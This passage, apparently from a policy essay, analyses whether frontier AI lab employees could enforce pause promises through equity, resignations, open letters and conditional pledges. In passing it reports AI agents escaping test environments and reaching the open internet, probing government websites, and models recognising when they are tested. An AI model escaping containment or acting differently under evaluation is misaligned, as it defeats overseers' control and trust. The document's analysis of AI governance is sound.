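But donors may care about what their gifts can do, and matching increases the amount at stake. Suppose the employee in the example pledges $1 million of vested shares and the company adds $3 million. A 30% fall would cost charities $1.2 million, as much as the employee could personally lose in the worst row of the table. Someone who joined Anthropic to earn money for malaria prevention could sincerely conclude that a pause would lead to deaths. Their financial interest would then become a principled one, which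 they might find easier to defend to colleagues and to themselves.

The founders matter most here because they help decide whether to pause. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued their combined holding at about $99 billion. At the November offer price, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion, and the remaining 20% would still leave the founders with $28 billion. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder could keep a larger share of their equity if a pause lowered the share price.

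### The OpenAI exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose all their vested equity, which is supposed to belong to the employee, if they refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or signed it and then broke it. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that the agreement barred them from criticising the company, even truthfully, and from revealing that the agreement existed.

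Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems became more capable. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit paperwork, which included a non-disparagement clause, and expected to lose his vested equity as a result. He told the New York Times that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, and he had written online that it made up around 85% of his family's net worth.

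After Piper's first article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause, which he said he had not known about. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that Altman had signed, perhaps without reading every page. They gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity, including the power to keep them out of share sales.

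Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from earlier promises not to criticise the company, unless it had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo kept his equity and helped organise the *Right to Warn* letter the following month. Former employees must still protect confidential information, which can include what a model can do.

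The old terms would have made it very expensive to reveal a broken pause promise. In the worked example, an employee who resigned before the tender offer would give up $2 million of unvested shares. Speaking out under the old terms would have put their $2 million of vested shares at risk as well. OpenAI apparently never carried out the threat, but it may still have kept people silent. Kokotajlo's refusal is remarkable partly because so few others are known to have refused.

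OpenAI could also have punished critics by excluding them from tender offers. In June 2024, CNBC reported that the company had agreed to treat current and former employees alike in future sales. Six months later, in the sale to SoftBank, the limit was $10 million per person for both groups, but only current employees could be sure of selling that much. A former employee with $10 million of shares might therefore have been able to sell only $2 million of them, with no guarantee that OpenAI would allow another sale.

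A stock market listing takes this power away from the company. Once Anthropic's lock-up ends, a former employee who has criticised the company will be able to sell vested shares on the open market.

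## What staff believe, and how hiring and departures change it

Employees who own the same number of shares can still disagree about whether their company should ever pause. Most of the public evidence on what staff think comes from the July 2026 letter, whose signers asked the US government for tools to slow AI, a much milder step than a pause.

### What the July 2026 statement asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a signed statement, says that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. It says the world may need to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow them all down together. Its signers ask only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance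 tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The employees who signed the open letter don't ask any employer to stop, and they don't ask the government to slow anything down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz credits this restraint with attracting so many signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wanted them to say that society may need the option to stop. Mowshowitz preferred that wording but thought the word "stop" would have meant many fewer signatures. If he is right, many of the signers would not have backed a statement that mentioned a pause.

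The statement had 1,134 signers when it appeared on 28 July. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) put the number at 1,273 two days later. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 1,324 signers by 2 August, including Ilya Sutskever, who by then worked at another AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the launch-day list, shows 533 signers at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 worked elsewhere, mostly at smaller companies. Almost a quarter of the signers (267) withheld their names.

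Many signers gave no job title or only "Member of Technical Staff", which covers researchers and engineers of every kind, so the list can't be broken down properly by role. At least seven signers have pretraining in their titles, six of them at OpenAI. The list also includes recruiters and salespeople.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders also signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman is not among the executives at the top of the list, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies.

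An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive, which takes little courage. The signatures are decent evidence that many staff are worried about the pace of AI, but very little evidence of who would defy an employer that broke a pause promise. One of Mowshowitz's readers drew a similar contrast with the letter OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023, which worked because it pressured management.

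### What the signers wrote

Seventy people had commented by the end of the first day, and they disagreed a good deal about slowing down. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called it "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.

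Others signed with reservations. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, warned that a careless attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, said the United States should not slow down while its competitors advance. Another OpenAI signer, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping".

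Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and summed up their view as "they don't want a pause". He told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they were worried about how the technology was advancing, and that the companies wanted the option of slowing down later with a third party's support. This is one person's impression, and Carroll's comment shows that it does not fit everyone, but it does fit the wording the signers agreed to.

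The comments also mix up questions that matter separately for a pause promise, such as whether a company should pause alone and whether it should keep a promise to do so. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Someone who believes that might oppose a unilateral pause and still think a company should keep its promises, even one it should never have made. The statement doesn't mention existing promises, so signers didn't have to decide whether a company should keep a promise to pause alone.

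### Signers as a share of each workforce

On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask compared the number of signers at each company with the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz quotes his figures. The table adds OpenAI's headcount from March 2026 and the headcount it planned to reach by December.

| Company | Signers | Headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 (LinkedIn) | 9.8% |
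| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 (LinkedIn) | 3.3% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 4,500 (March 2026) | 7.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 8,000 (planned for December 2026) | 4.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 (LinkedIn) | 1.9% |

LinkedIn's headcount for Anthropic is close to the roughly 5,300 employees reported when the company listed in November, so it is probably right that about one in ten of its staff had signed. LinkedIn's headcount for OpenAI looks too high because it exceeds the company's own year-end target. Between 4% and 8% of OpenAI's staff had signed, based on the other two headcounts.

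Google's share is the least reliable. Trask divided all the signers from Google by the headcount of DeepMind alone, although some work elsewhere in the company, including a security officer at Google Cloud. A meaningful share is even harder to calculate for Meta, because most of its employees have nothing to do with training frontier models. Its 62 signers would be a tiny share of the whole company whatever its AI researchers thought.

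The 90% of Anthropic's staff who did not sign the statement did not necessarily oppose it. The total grew by 190 in the five days after the launch, so some of the people missing from the first count signed later. Others may not have seen the statement, may have thought it too weak, or may dislike signing petitions. Mowshowitz suspects that the organisers focused on senior people, because far more than 4% of the best-known people signed.

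The percentages are therefore a minimum for how many employees support the statement, but not for how many want a pause, since some signers say they oppose one. The low numbers do suggest that the mood was nothing like that at OpenAI in November 2023, when staff believed their company was about to collapse and 97% of them signed an open letter within a day.

### What surveys can add

Signers are volunteers, so a survey of randomly chosen employees would be much better evidence of what staff believe. No one seems to have published such a survey asking staff at frontier developers whether they would support a pause.

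AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, has come closest to surveying the relevant staff. With Coventry University, it designed an anonymous survey for anyone who works at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Microsoft AI. The survey asks about barriers to speaking up, the channels for doing so, and how companies handle concerns. AIWI says it will publish a report, which could help show how likely staff are to act if their company breaks a promise. But the listed topics don't include slowing down. Respondents also choose whether to take part and need not name their employer, so it will be hard to calculate a response rate for any one company.

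Companies may not welcome outsiders questioning their staff. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI ran a campaign asking one AI company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels, and the company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

An older survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), drew 51 replies from the 92 experts contacted at AI developers, universities and civil society, a good response rate (55.4%, according to GovAI's *New Survey*). Participants rated how strongly they agreed with 50 statements about what developers should do, and they broadly agreed on many safety practices. The sample was mixed and chosen for expertise, so the answers don't show what a typical engineer believes. Agreeing that a company should do something is also much easier than risking a job over it, so the results are weak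 evidence of what participants would do.

A 2024 report commissioned by the US government described serious worries among employees at leading developers. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes one of the report's co-authors as saying that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". This suggests that the worry existed two years before *Pacing the Frontier*, but it doesn't show what proportion of staff shared it.

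The larger surveys of AI researchers don't directly measure what company staff believe. They mostly sample people who publish at academic conferences, many of whom have never worked at a frontier developer and would lose no equity in a pause. In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a survey that would ask frontier researchers about their beliefs and also about when their concern would lead them to act.

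Measured staff support for a pause promise would depend heavily on the wording of the question. Many more people would probably say yes to "Should AI development slow down?" than to "Should your employer pause if its own conditions are met and its rivals carry on?" Fewer still might say yes to "Would you refuse to work on the training run if it didn't?" Leaders deciding whether to break a promise would most need the answer to the last question, but employees may not know it themselves until they face the choice. A developer could easily ask all three, since Anthropic has already polled its research staff about their output.

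### How fast the companies have grown

Even a perfect survey would soon be out of date, because so many of the people are new.

| Company | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | About 5,300 (November) |
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | 4,500 (March), with 8,000 planned by December |

The 2023 figures come from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. OpenAI's 2026 figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*, which cites the Financial Times.

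Anthropic is more than 60 times as large as it was at the start of 2023. Even if all 300 people it employed late that year had stayed, they would make up less than 6% of the company. At OpenAI, 747 people signed the letter demanding Altman's return. If all of them had stayed, they would have been 17% of the staff in March 2026, and they would be about 9% if the company grew to 8,000. The revolt shows how OpenAI's staff behaved in 2023, but at least five in six of the people there who would react to a pause today had not yet joined.

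### Hiring selection and selective departure

The average opinion in a workforce can change without anyone changing their mind. Hiring selection is the change caused by who applies and whom the company chooses. Selective departure is the change caused by people with certain views leaving more often than others.

Most of OpenAI's planned hires in 2026 were in product development, engineering, research and sales, and Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the plan to a push to sell AI to businesses. Someone who joins to sell software to banks may have no view on a training pause, or may never have heard of the company's safety framework. Recent hires also know that earlier ones became rich, so money probably attracts a larger share of applicants than it did in 2021.

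Selection can also work in the other direction. Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety. About 10% of its staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a higher share than at OpenAI on any of the headcounts above. Anthropic may attract worried people, but the example set by its chief executive and co-founders could explain the difference just as well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100 staff and 40 of them favour keeping a promise to pause. It then hires 400 people, 40 of whom (10%) agree. Meanwhile, half of the original 40 leave, perhaps because they think the company has become reckless, and nobody else leaves. The company now has 480 staff, and the share who favour keeping the promise has fallen from 40% to 12.5% (60 people).

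| Invented case | Staff | In favour of a pause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Half of the 40 leave, no hiring | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| 400 hires, nobody leaves | 500 | 80 | 16% |
| 400 hires, and half of the 40 leave | 480 | 60 | 12.5% |

Hiring accounts for most of the decline. It would have reduced the share to 16% by itself, and departures lower it by only another 3.5 percentage points. A company that grows this fast could keep all of its early idealists and still end up with a workforce that mostly doesn't share their views.

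But the number of people who favour a pause has risen from 40 to 60. The share matters for a vote or a petition, while a walkout depends on whether enough hard-to-replace people take part. If the 20 who left ran the main training systems and the 40 who joined work in customer support, supporters have lost most of their leverage even though there are more of them.

The new hires' jobs also matter. Suppose all of the original staff were researchers, but only 100 of the 400 hires are. If 25 of those 100 favour a pause, then 45 of the company's 180 researchers do, or 25%. That is twice the share among all staff, so a company-wide survey would understate how much trouble the company could expect from the people it most needs.

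Hirschman's point about the Nigerian railways applies to the 20 who left. They were presumably among the employees most likely to object to a broken promise, and their colleagues now have fewer people to object with. Some who stay may also conclude from the departures that objecting is useless.

The list of signers includes Jacob Coxon and Sofia Liguori, who have since resigned from Anthropic and Google DeepMind respectively, and the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October. These departures hint that worried staff leave more often, but five out of more than 1,100 signers is weak evidence, because companies of this size lose people all the time. Testing the idea would require tracking signers and similar colleagues who didn't sign for a year or two, then comparing how many left. An outsider could start with the 867 launch-day signers whose names are public.

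### Alarm among capabilities staff and executives

Hiring and departures would matter much less if remaining staff changed their minds, and in 2026 some clearly did. For support to return to 40% in the example, 132 of the 420 staff who don't favour a pause would have to start favouring one. That is nearly a third of them, but one frightening incident can affect everyone in a company at once.

The escape of OpenAI's models in July, and the attack on Hugging Face that followed, seems to have had some of this effect. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it a "clear and undeniable warning sign" in a comment on the statement. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios.

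Some employees whose own work a pause would stop have also become alarmed. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models take over more of the team's work every month and that it would be prudent to have a way to slow down. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, had once wished big improvements in training were easier to find, but now half wished they were harder to find.

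One doubt about staff enforcement is that the people who worry most tend to be safety researchers, and a company can train models without them. These comments partly answer that doubt, because Anthropic could not easily do without its head of pretraining. But Joseph wrote only about having the ability to slow down, and gave no sign of being prepared to leave over it.

In 2023, TIME noted that no Meta employees had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Three years later, 62 Meta employees, including the chief scientist of the company's AI division, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The newer statement is easier to sign because it doesn't mention extinction. Meta also recruited many AI researchers between the two statements, so some of the change may be due to hiring rather than to employees changing their minds.

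OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than any other executive when he wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment (giving models the right goals) and monitoring (detecting when they have the wrong ones) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Around the same time, Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, warned that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible".

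Executives can sound alarmed without changing what their companies do. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, told his followers to compare AI companies' warnings with their lobbying, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company still won't slow down alone.

The alarm of 2026 has probably increased support for a joint slowdown more than support for a unilateral pause. A researcher who has become frightened of advanced AI may also have become more afraid that a careless rival will build it first. Shared alarm would still make a pause easier to carry out if leaders chose one, because fewer staff would think it absurd. If leaders instead broke their promise to pause, many employees might give them the benefit of the doubt because the leaders had sounded so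 worried.

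## Whether threats to resign are credible

Alarmed employees gain leverage over a company only if its leaders believe they would really leave. The leaders have some reason to doubt this, because a threat to resign is easy to make and carrying it out can cost an employee millions of dollars.

### What makes a threat credible

Leaders will take a threat to resign seriously only if the employee could bear to leave and the company would suffer from the loss. The threat must also have a clear trigger, so that both sides know when the employee is supposed to act on it.

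The employee in the earlier worked example would give up $2 million of unvested shares by quitting over a broken promise. Leaders who know that this person has few savings will probably suspect a bluff. They will worry more if they know a rival has offered to replace the shares. Because the threat's credibility depends on what leaders know, an employee whose savings are a secret may be ready to leave and still fail to deter them.

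A threat to resign if the company "becomes reckless" is weak, because people can argue about what is reckless. The threat is much stronger if it names an event that everyone on the project will know about, such as starting the next large training run before the monitoring system passes its tests. Anthropic's 2023 promise made threats like this fairly easy to write. They are harder to write under its current policy, which depends partly on what competitors have built, because staff often can't find that out.

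Without a clear trigger, a company can also break its promise in small steps. It might shorten one test, then make an exception for a small run, then for a larger one. Few people would give up $2 million over any single step.

A good trigger for resigning also leaves the company a way to keep the employee. If someone plans to leave whatever happens, the threat gives leaders no reason to change course.

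An employee who threatens to resign if the company breaks the pause may still reconsider after the breach, when resigning would mean losing the job without preventing anything. Telling colleagues about the threat makes it more embarrassing to back down, but it also gives the company time to prepare a replacement or find a reason to fire the employee first.

### After the resignation

Once an employee has left, the company can't undo the loss by behaving better, unless it hopes to rehire them. The former employee can no longer refuse work, see test results or threaten to leave. If they were one of the few people who would have noticed the next breach, the company is also harder to monitor.

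Employees who resign do gain freedom to speak. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that he had left OpenAI partly for that reason. A few days later he told New York City Council that OpenAI had taken days to discover that its agents had reached the open internet during the July incident. He had left more than two years before the incident, so he presumably learned about it from others.

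Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, appeared at the same hearing. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan 2026) reports that Turner had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. By Turner's account, Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. After leaving, Turner could describe this freely but could no longer delay the next contract from inside the company.

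### The talent market

Sought-after researchers can credibly threaten to resign because other companies are eager to hire them. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's chief technology officer accused him of exaggerating. The investment firm SignalFire estimated that year that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. People who resign also sometimes return to their old company. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI.

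Companies pay heavily to keep people. The Verge reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, in instalments over two years. The instalments make threats to leave less credible. Someone promised $2 million in eight quarterly payments, for example, would lose $1.5 million by quitting after six months.

The credibility of a threat to resign also depends on the law on non-compete clauses, which bar an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce almost all of them. British courts will enforce one if it protects a legitimate interest and lasts no longer than is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain had non-competes of up to a year, during which Google kept paying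 them. The pay makes leaving affordable, but a year away from the latest models could damage a researcher's career.

Foreign staff face a much tighter deadline. About two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied elsewhere, according to figures cited in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* Some have become citizens or permanent residents, but those on visas such as the H-1B for skilled workers have 60 days to find a new sponsor after their job ends. A well-known researcher could probably find one at a rival developer in that time. Leaving the industry, or spending six months deciding what to do, would be far harder.

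### Where the work goes

A researcher who can easily find another job at a rival loses little by resigning, but may then do the same work there. Suppose companies A and B each have ten researchers, each researcher produces one unit of progress a month, and two of A's researchers resign because it broke a promise to pause. If both join B and remain as productive, the two companies together still produce 20 units a month.

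| What the two researchers do | Progress at A | Progress at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Join B at once | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Wait out a one-year non-compete, then join B | 8 | 10, then 12 | 18, then 20 |
| Leave the industry | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The researchers would harm A most by joining B, because A would then fall four units a month behind instead of two. But their move wouldn't slow AI overall. So the threat most likely to frighten A's leaders would also achieve the least if the researchers had to carry it out.

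Moving from company A to company B can still be worthwhile if B is more careful, or if the departure persuades A to keep its next promise. Researchers are also less interchangeable than the example assumes, so someone who moves to a company with more computing power may speed up AI overall.

Non-competes make a threat to join a rival less credible, but they also delay when people who resign can start contributing to a competitor. Someone who wanted to slow the whole industry might therefore do more by resigning in London, where non-competes can be enforced, than in San Francisco, where they generally can't.

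### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His job was to make models more powerful, so safety staff aren't the only employees who leave over safety.

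Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

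In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, the former employee said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, and he did not accuse it of breaking a promise. He feared that competitive pressure would eventually lead it to skip steps in its oversight. He also worried that models were becoming harder to monitor, and said that their awareness of being tested was now a daily part of working with them.

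Coxon told Axios that he left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. This makes his warning easier to believe, but he still had his OpenAI equity, and he gave up only four months' progress towards a grant, which is easier than giving up years of it.

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly backed him while still working at Anthropic. Hubinger added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

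In a thread archived by the newsletter The Code, Marks also wrote that many AI developers' staff "desperately want to slow down". Marks said that they worked at Anthropic anyway in the hope that safety research would make extinction less likely. If senior staff are both the most worried and the most convinced that they should stay, leaders have less reason to fear losing them.

Coxon's announcement drew 159 million views and Hubinger's reply drew 41 million, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton 2026). Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets, as Gizmodo noted, and Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years. The timing probably helped, since models had broken out of test environments that summer and Anthropic was preparing to go public. But a warning is also more persuasive from someone who gives up a job and shares than from someone who keeps both.

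Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's post did not say what anyone should do about the danger. The post worked as a public warning without a proposal, but it was a weak way to pressure Anthropic because Coxon had already resigned and the company could not win him back by meeting a demand. He did urge other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions", but no mass walkout followed.

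Politicians responded within days. US lawmakers called for new rules on AI, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). A British parliamentary committee invited Coxon to give evidence, according to Koopman's *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (2026).

Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testified at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited him, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people after her office warned that it could subpoena them.

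Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). According to Stan, Coxon also said that AI now writes most of the code at AI companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Regulators struggle to get this kind of detail from outside, but his knowledge of it will soon be out of date.

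It is harder to say whether he changed what the companies did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown four days after the resignation, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also promised independent evaluators ongoing access. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026).

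The resignation may have sped up these announcements. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for voluntary steps to slow down two days before Coxon quit, and both companies had already paused some work after the summer's incidents. OpenAI halted training again later in September after its agents probed government websites. Nothing suggests that either company stopped a training run because Coxon had left. Giving evaluators access is useful, but it is a much smaller concession than a pause.

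### The exit that created Anthropic

Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Newton writes that they thought their colleagues paid too little attention to safety. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, so OpenAI lost people it would have struggled to replace, but it still released ChatGPT the following year.

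The founders gained far more influence over AI by leaving than Coxon did. They wrote the first safety framework, which other companies imitated. They also gave OpenAI's worried staff somewhere else to work, which made later threats to leave OpenAI more credible.

But they also created Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival. Each company now has to consider the other whenever it thinks about pausing. Coxon quit over the race between them.

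It is unclear whether AI would have advanced more slowly if the founders had stayed at OpenAI. They might have restrained the company from inside, or they might have built larger models for it. Their departure shows that employees who leave may start a new rival, so counting only the time they save an existing rival can understate their effect.

### A hundred researchers deciding whether to leave

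By resigning, one researcher can rarely hurt a company enough to deter it. A large group might, but each member may be willing to leave only if enough others do.

Suppose a company with 100 key researchers has broken a pause promise, and each researcher must decide at the same time whether to resign. If a researcher resigns along with at least 40 others, the company is in serious trouble and will probably rehire them on better terms. If fewer others resign, the company lets them leave for good. The invented payoffs below put a dollar value on everything a researcher cares about, including money, career, conscience and the opinion of colleagues.

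| Number of others who leave | If this researcher stays | If this researcher leaves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 39 | $0 | Loses $1 million | Stay |
| 40 to 99 | Loses $500,000 | Loses $200,000 | Leave |

A researcher who resigns alone loses $1 million, so nobody wants to go first. If everyone else is leaving, a researcher loses $500,000 by staying but only $200,000 by leaving, so nobody wants to stay. Both outcomes are stable because no individual can do better by acting differently from the rest. The same 100 people, with the same beliefs and savings, could therefore all stay or all leave.

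Whether each researcher leaves depends on whether they expect the others to leave. Let *q* be the probability that one researcher assigns to at least 40 others leaving. On average, staying costs that researcher $500,000 × *q*, and leaving costs $200,000 × *q* + $1 million × (1 − *q*). Leaving costs less only if *q* is above about 77%. Few people could be that sure their colleagues would leave without talking to them first.

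A good job market makes resigning easier. If a rival would replace most of a researcher's shares, so that leaving without enough others would cost only $300,000, the researcher would need to be just over 50% sure that enough others would leave too. Retention bonuses and short visa deadlines raise that threshold.

The result also depends on what people lose by staying. If the company would restore the pause once 40 people had left, a researcher might prefer to keep a comfortable job and let colleagues take the risk. A walkout by everybody would then no longer be stable, because a researcher would lose nothing by staying. Staff who threatened to leave OpenAI in November 2023 had less reason to stay, because the shares of anyone who did would probably have collapsed. By contrast, people who stay through a walkout over a broken pause promise might even get promoted.

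Real researchers also differ in how many others must leave before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that changing this number for one person can change what the whole group does. Suppose one of the 100 will leave regardless, another will leave if one person has, a third if two have, and so on up to 99. The first departure leads to the second, and eventually everyone leaves. But if the second person needs two departures instead of one, only the first person leaves.

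Leaders could therefore survey two almost identical workforces and fail to predict which would walk out. If few colleagues follow someone who resigns, that doesn't prove the rest are content. Coxon may have had many sympathisers at Anthropic who were each waiting for a few more people to resign first.

### The conditional pledge

The conditional pledge proposed in May 2026 is meant to solve this problem by letting people commit to stopping without having to go first. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* leaves open how many employees at each developer would have to sign (N) and how many months they would then stop capabilities work (K). It suggests surveying staff first to find out what they would accept.

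Instead of resigning, signers could take holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out without permission, or come to work and refuse to do anything but safety research. If the company did not fire them, they would keep the internal leverage they would lose by resigning.

In the example with 100 researchers, a pledge that took effect at 41 signatures would spare everyone the $1 million loss from leaving with too few others, because signers would keep working until 41 had signed. They could still break their word at that point, but each would expect at least 40 others to leave, which makes leaving the better choice. The pledge does less about people who would rather let others take the risk, since they can refuse to sign.

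Requiring N signers at every company makes the pledge fairer but much harder to trigger. The seven proposed companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each independently had a 70% chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven reaching it would be about 8%. For the first four alone, it would be 24%. Staff at the Chinese companies might also risk more than their jobs, because signing could draw their government's attention.

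It is hard to choose N for a pledge to resign that takes effect only once N employees have signed. The pledge may never take effect if N is high, but if N is low, the companies may barely slow down and can fire the signers without much disruption. The right N also depends on the company's size, since losing 50 people could cripple a small research team and go almost unnoticed at Google.

The hardest part may be hiding signers' identities from their employer, because the website would need each signer's real name and proof of employment. The obvious check is a message to a work email address, which the employer controls and may monitor. The author concludes that no way of confirming such an address is completely free of risk. An employer might also create false signers to make the count meaningless.

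With just a 5% chance that the company would discover a signer and cause the same $1 million loss, signing would cost $50,000 on average, even if the pledge never took effect. That is far less than the cost of walking out alone, but a lot to pay to add one name to the count of signers.

The published counts would not name the companies, so signers could see that one developer was delaying everyone else but not whether it was their own. They therefore wouldn't know where to recruit. People also change jobs often, and the count would soon be wrong unless those who moved withdrew their pledges.

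One argument is that even a failed pledge could be useful, because it would show governments that they can't rely on researchers to restrain the industry. But a low number of signatures would be hard to interpret. Staff might want a pause but distrust the website, or they might support a pause at their own company and see no point in waiting for DeepSeek.

Nobody seems to have run either the survey or the pledge. The author couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to try. Anyone who took it on would probably need to partner with a university or research institute, because the survey would ask identifiable people about plans they could lose their jobs over, and an ethics board would want to know how their names would be kept secret.

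## Quitting in protest or staying to organise

Researchers who sign a conditional pledge keep working until enough colleagues have joined them. Some critics think anyone who believes AI might kill everyone should have stopped already. In autumn 2026 this disagreement grew into a public argument about whether worried employees should quit at once or stay and try to change their companies.

### "Against SURA"

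On 31 October 2026 Scott Alexander published the essay "Against SURA". SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander says its supporters want companies and countries to stop without waiting for anyone else, and want worried employees to quit whatever their role, even if they think their company is better than its rivals.

Three weeks earlier, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, had made a milder appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He accepted that there are real reasons to stay, since insiders have information and resources that the public lacks, but he didn't think the companies' safety work was slowing the race enough. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded that tries to build safe AI and has more than $200 million in commitments from Canada and Germany.

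Alexander's first choice is a pause that every government agrees to, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He wants to protect a fallback he calls Plan C. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) summarises it as a plan in which the careful developers first build as large a lead as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and use their lead to make one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

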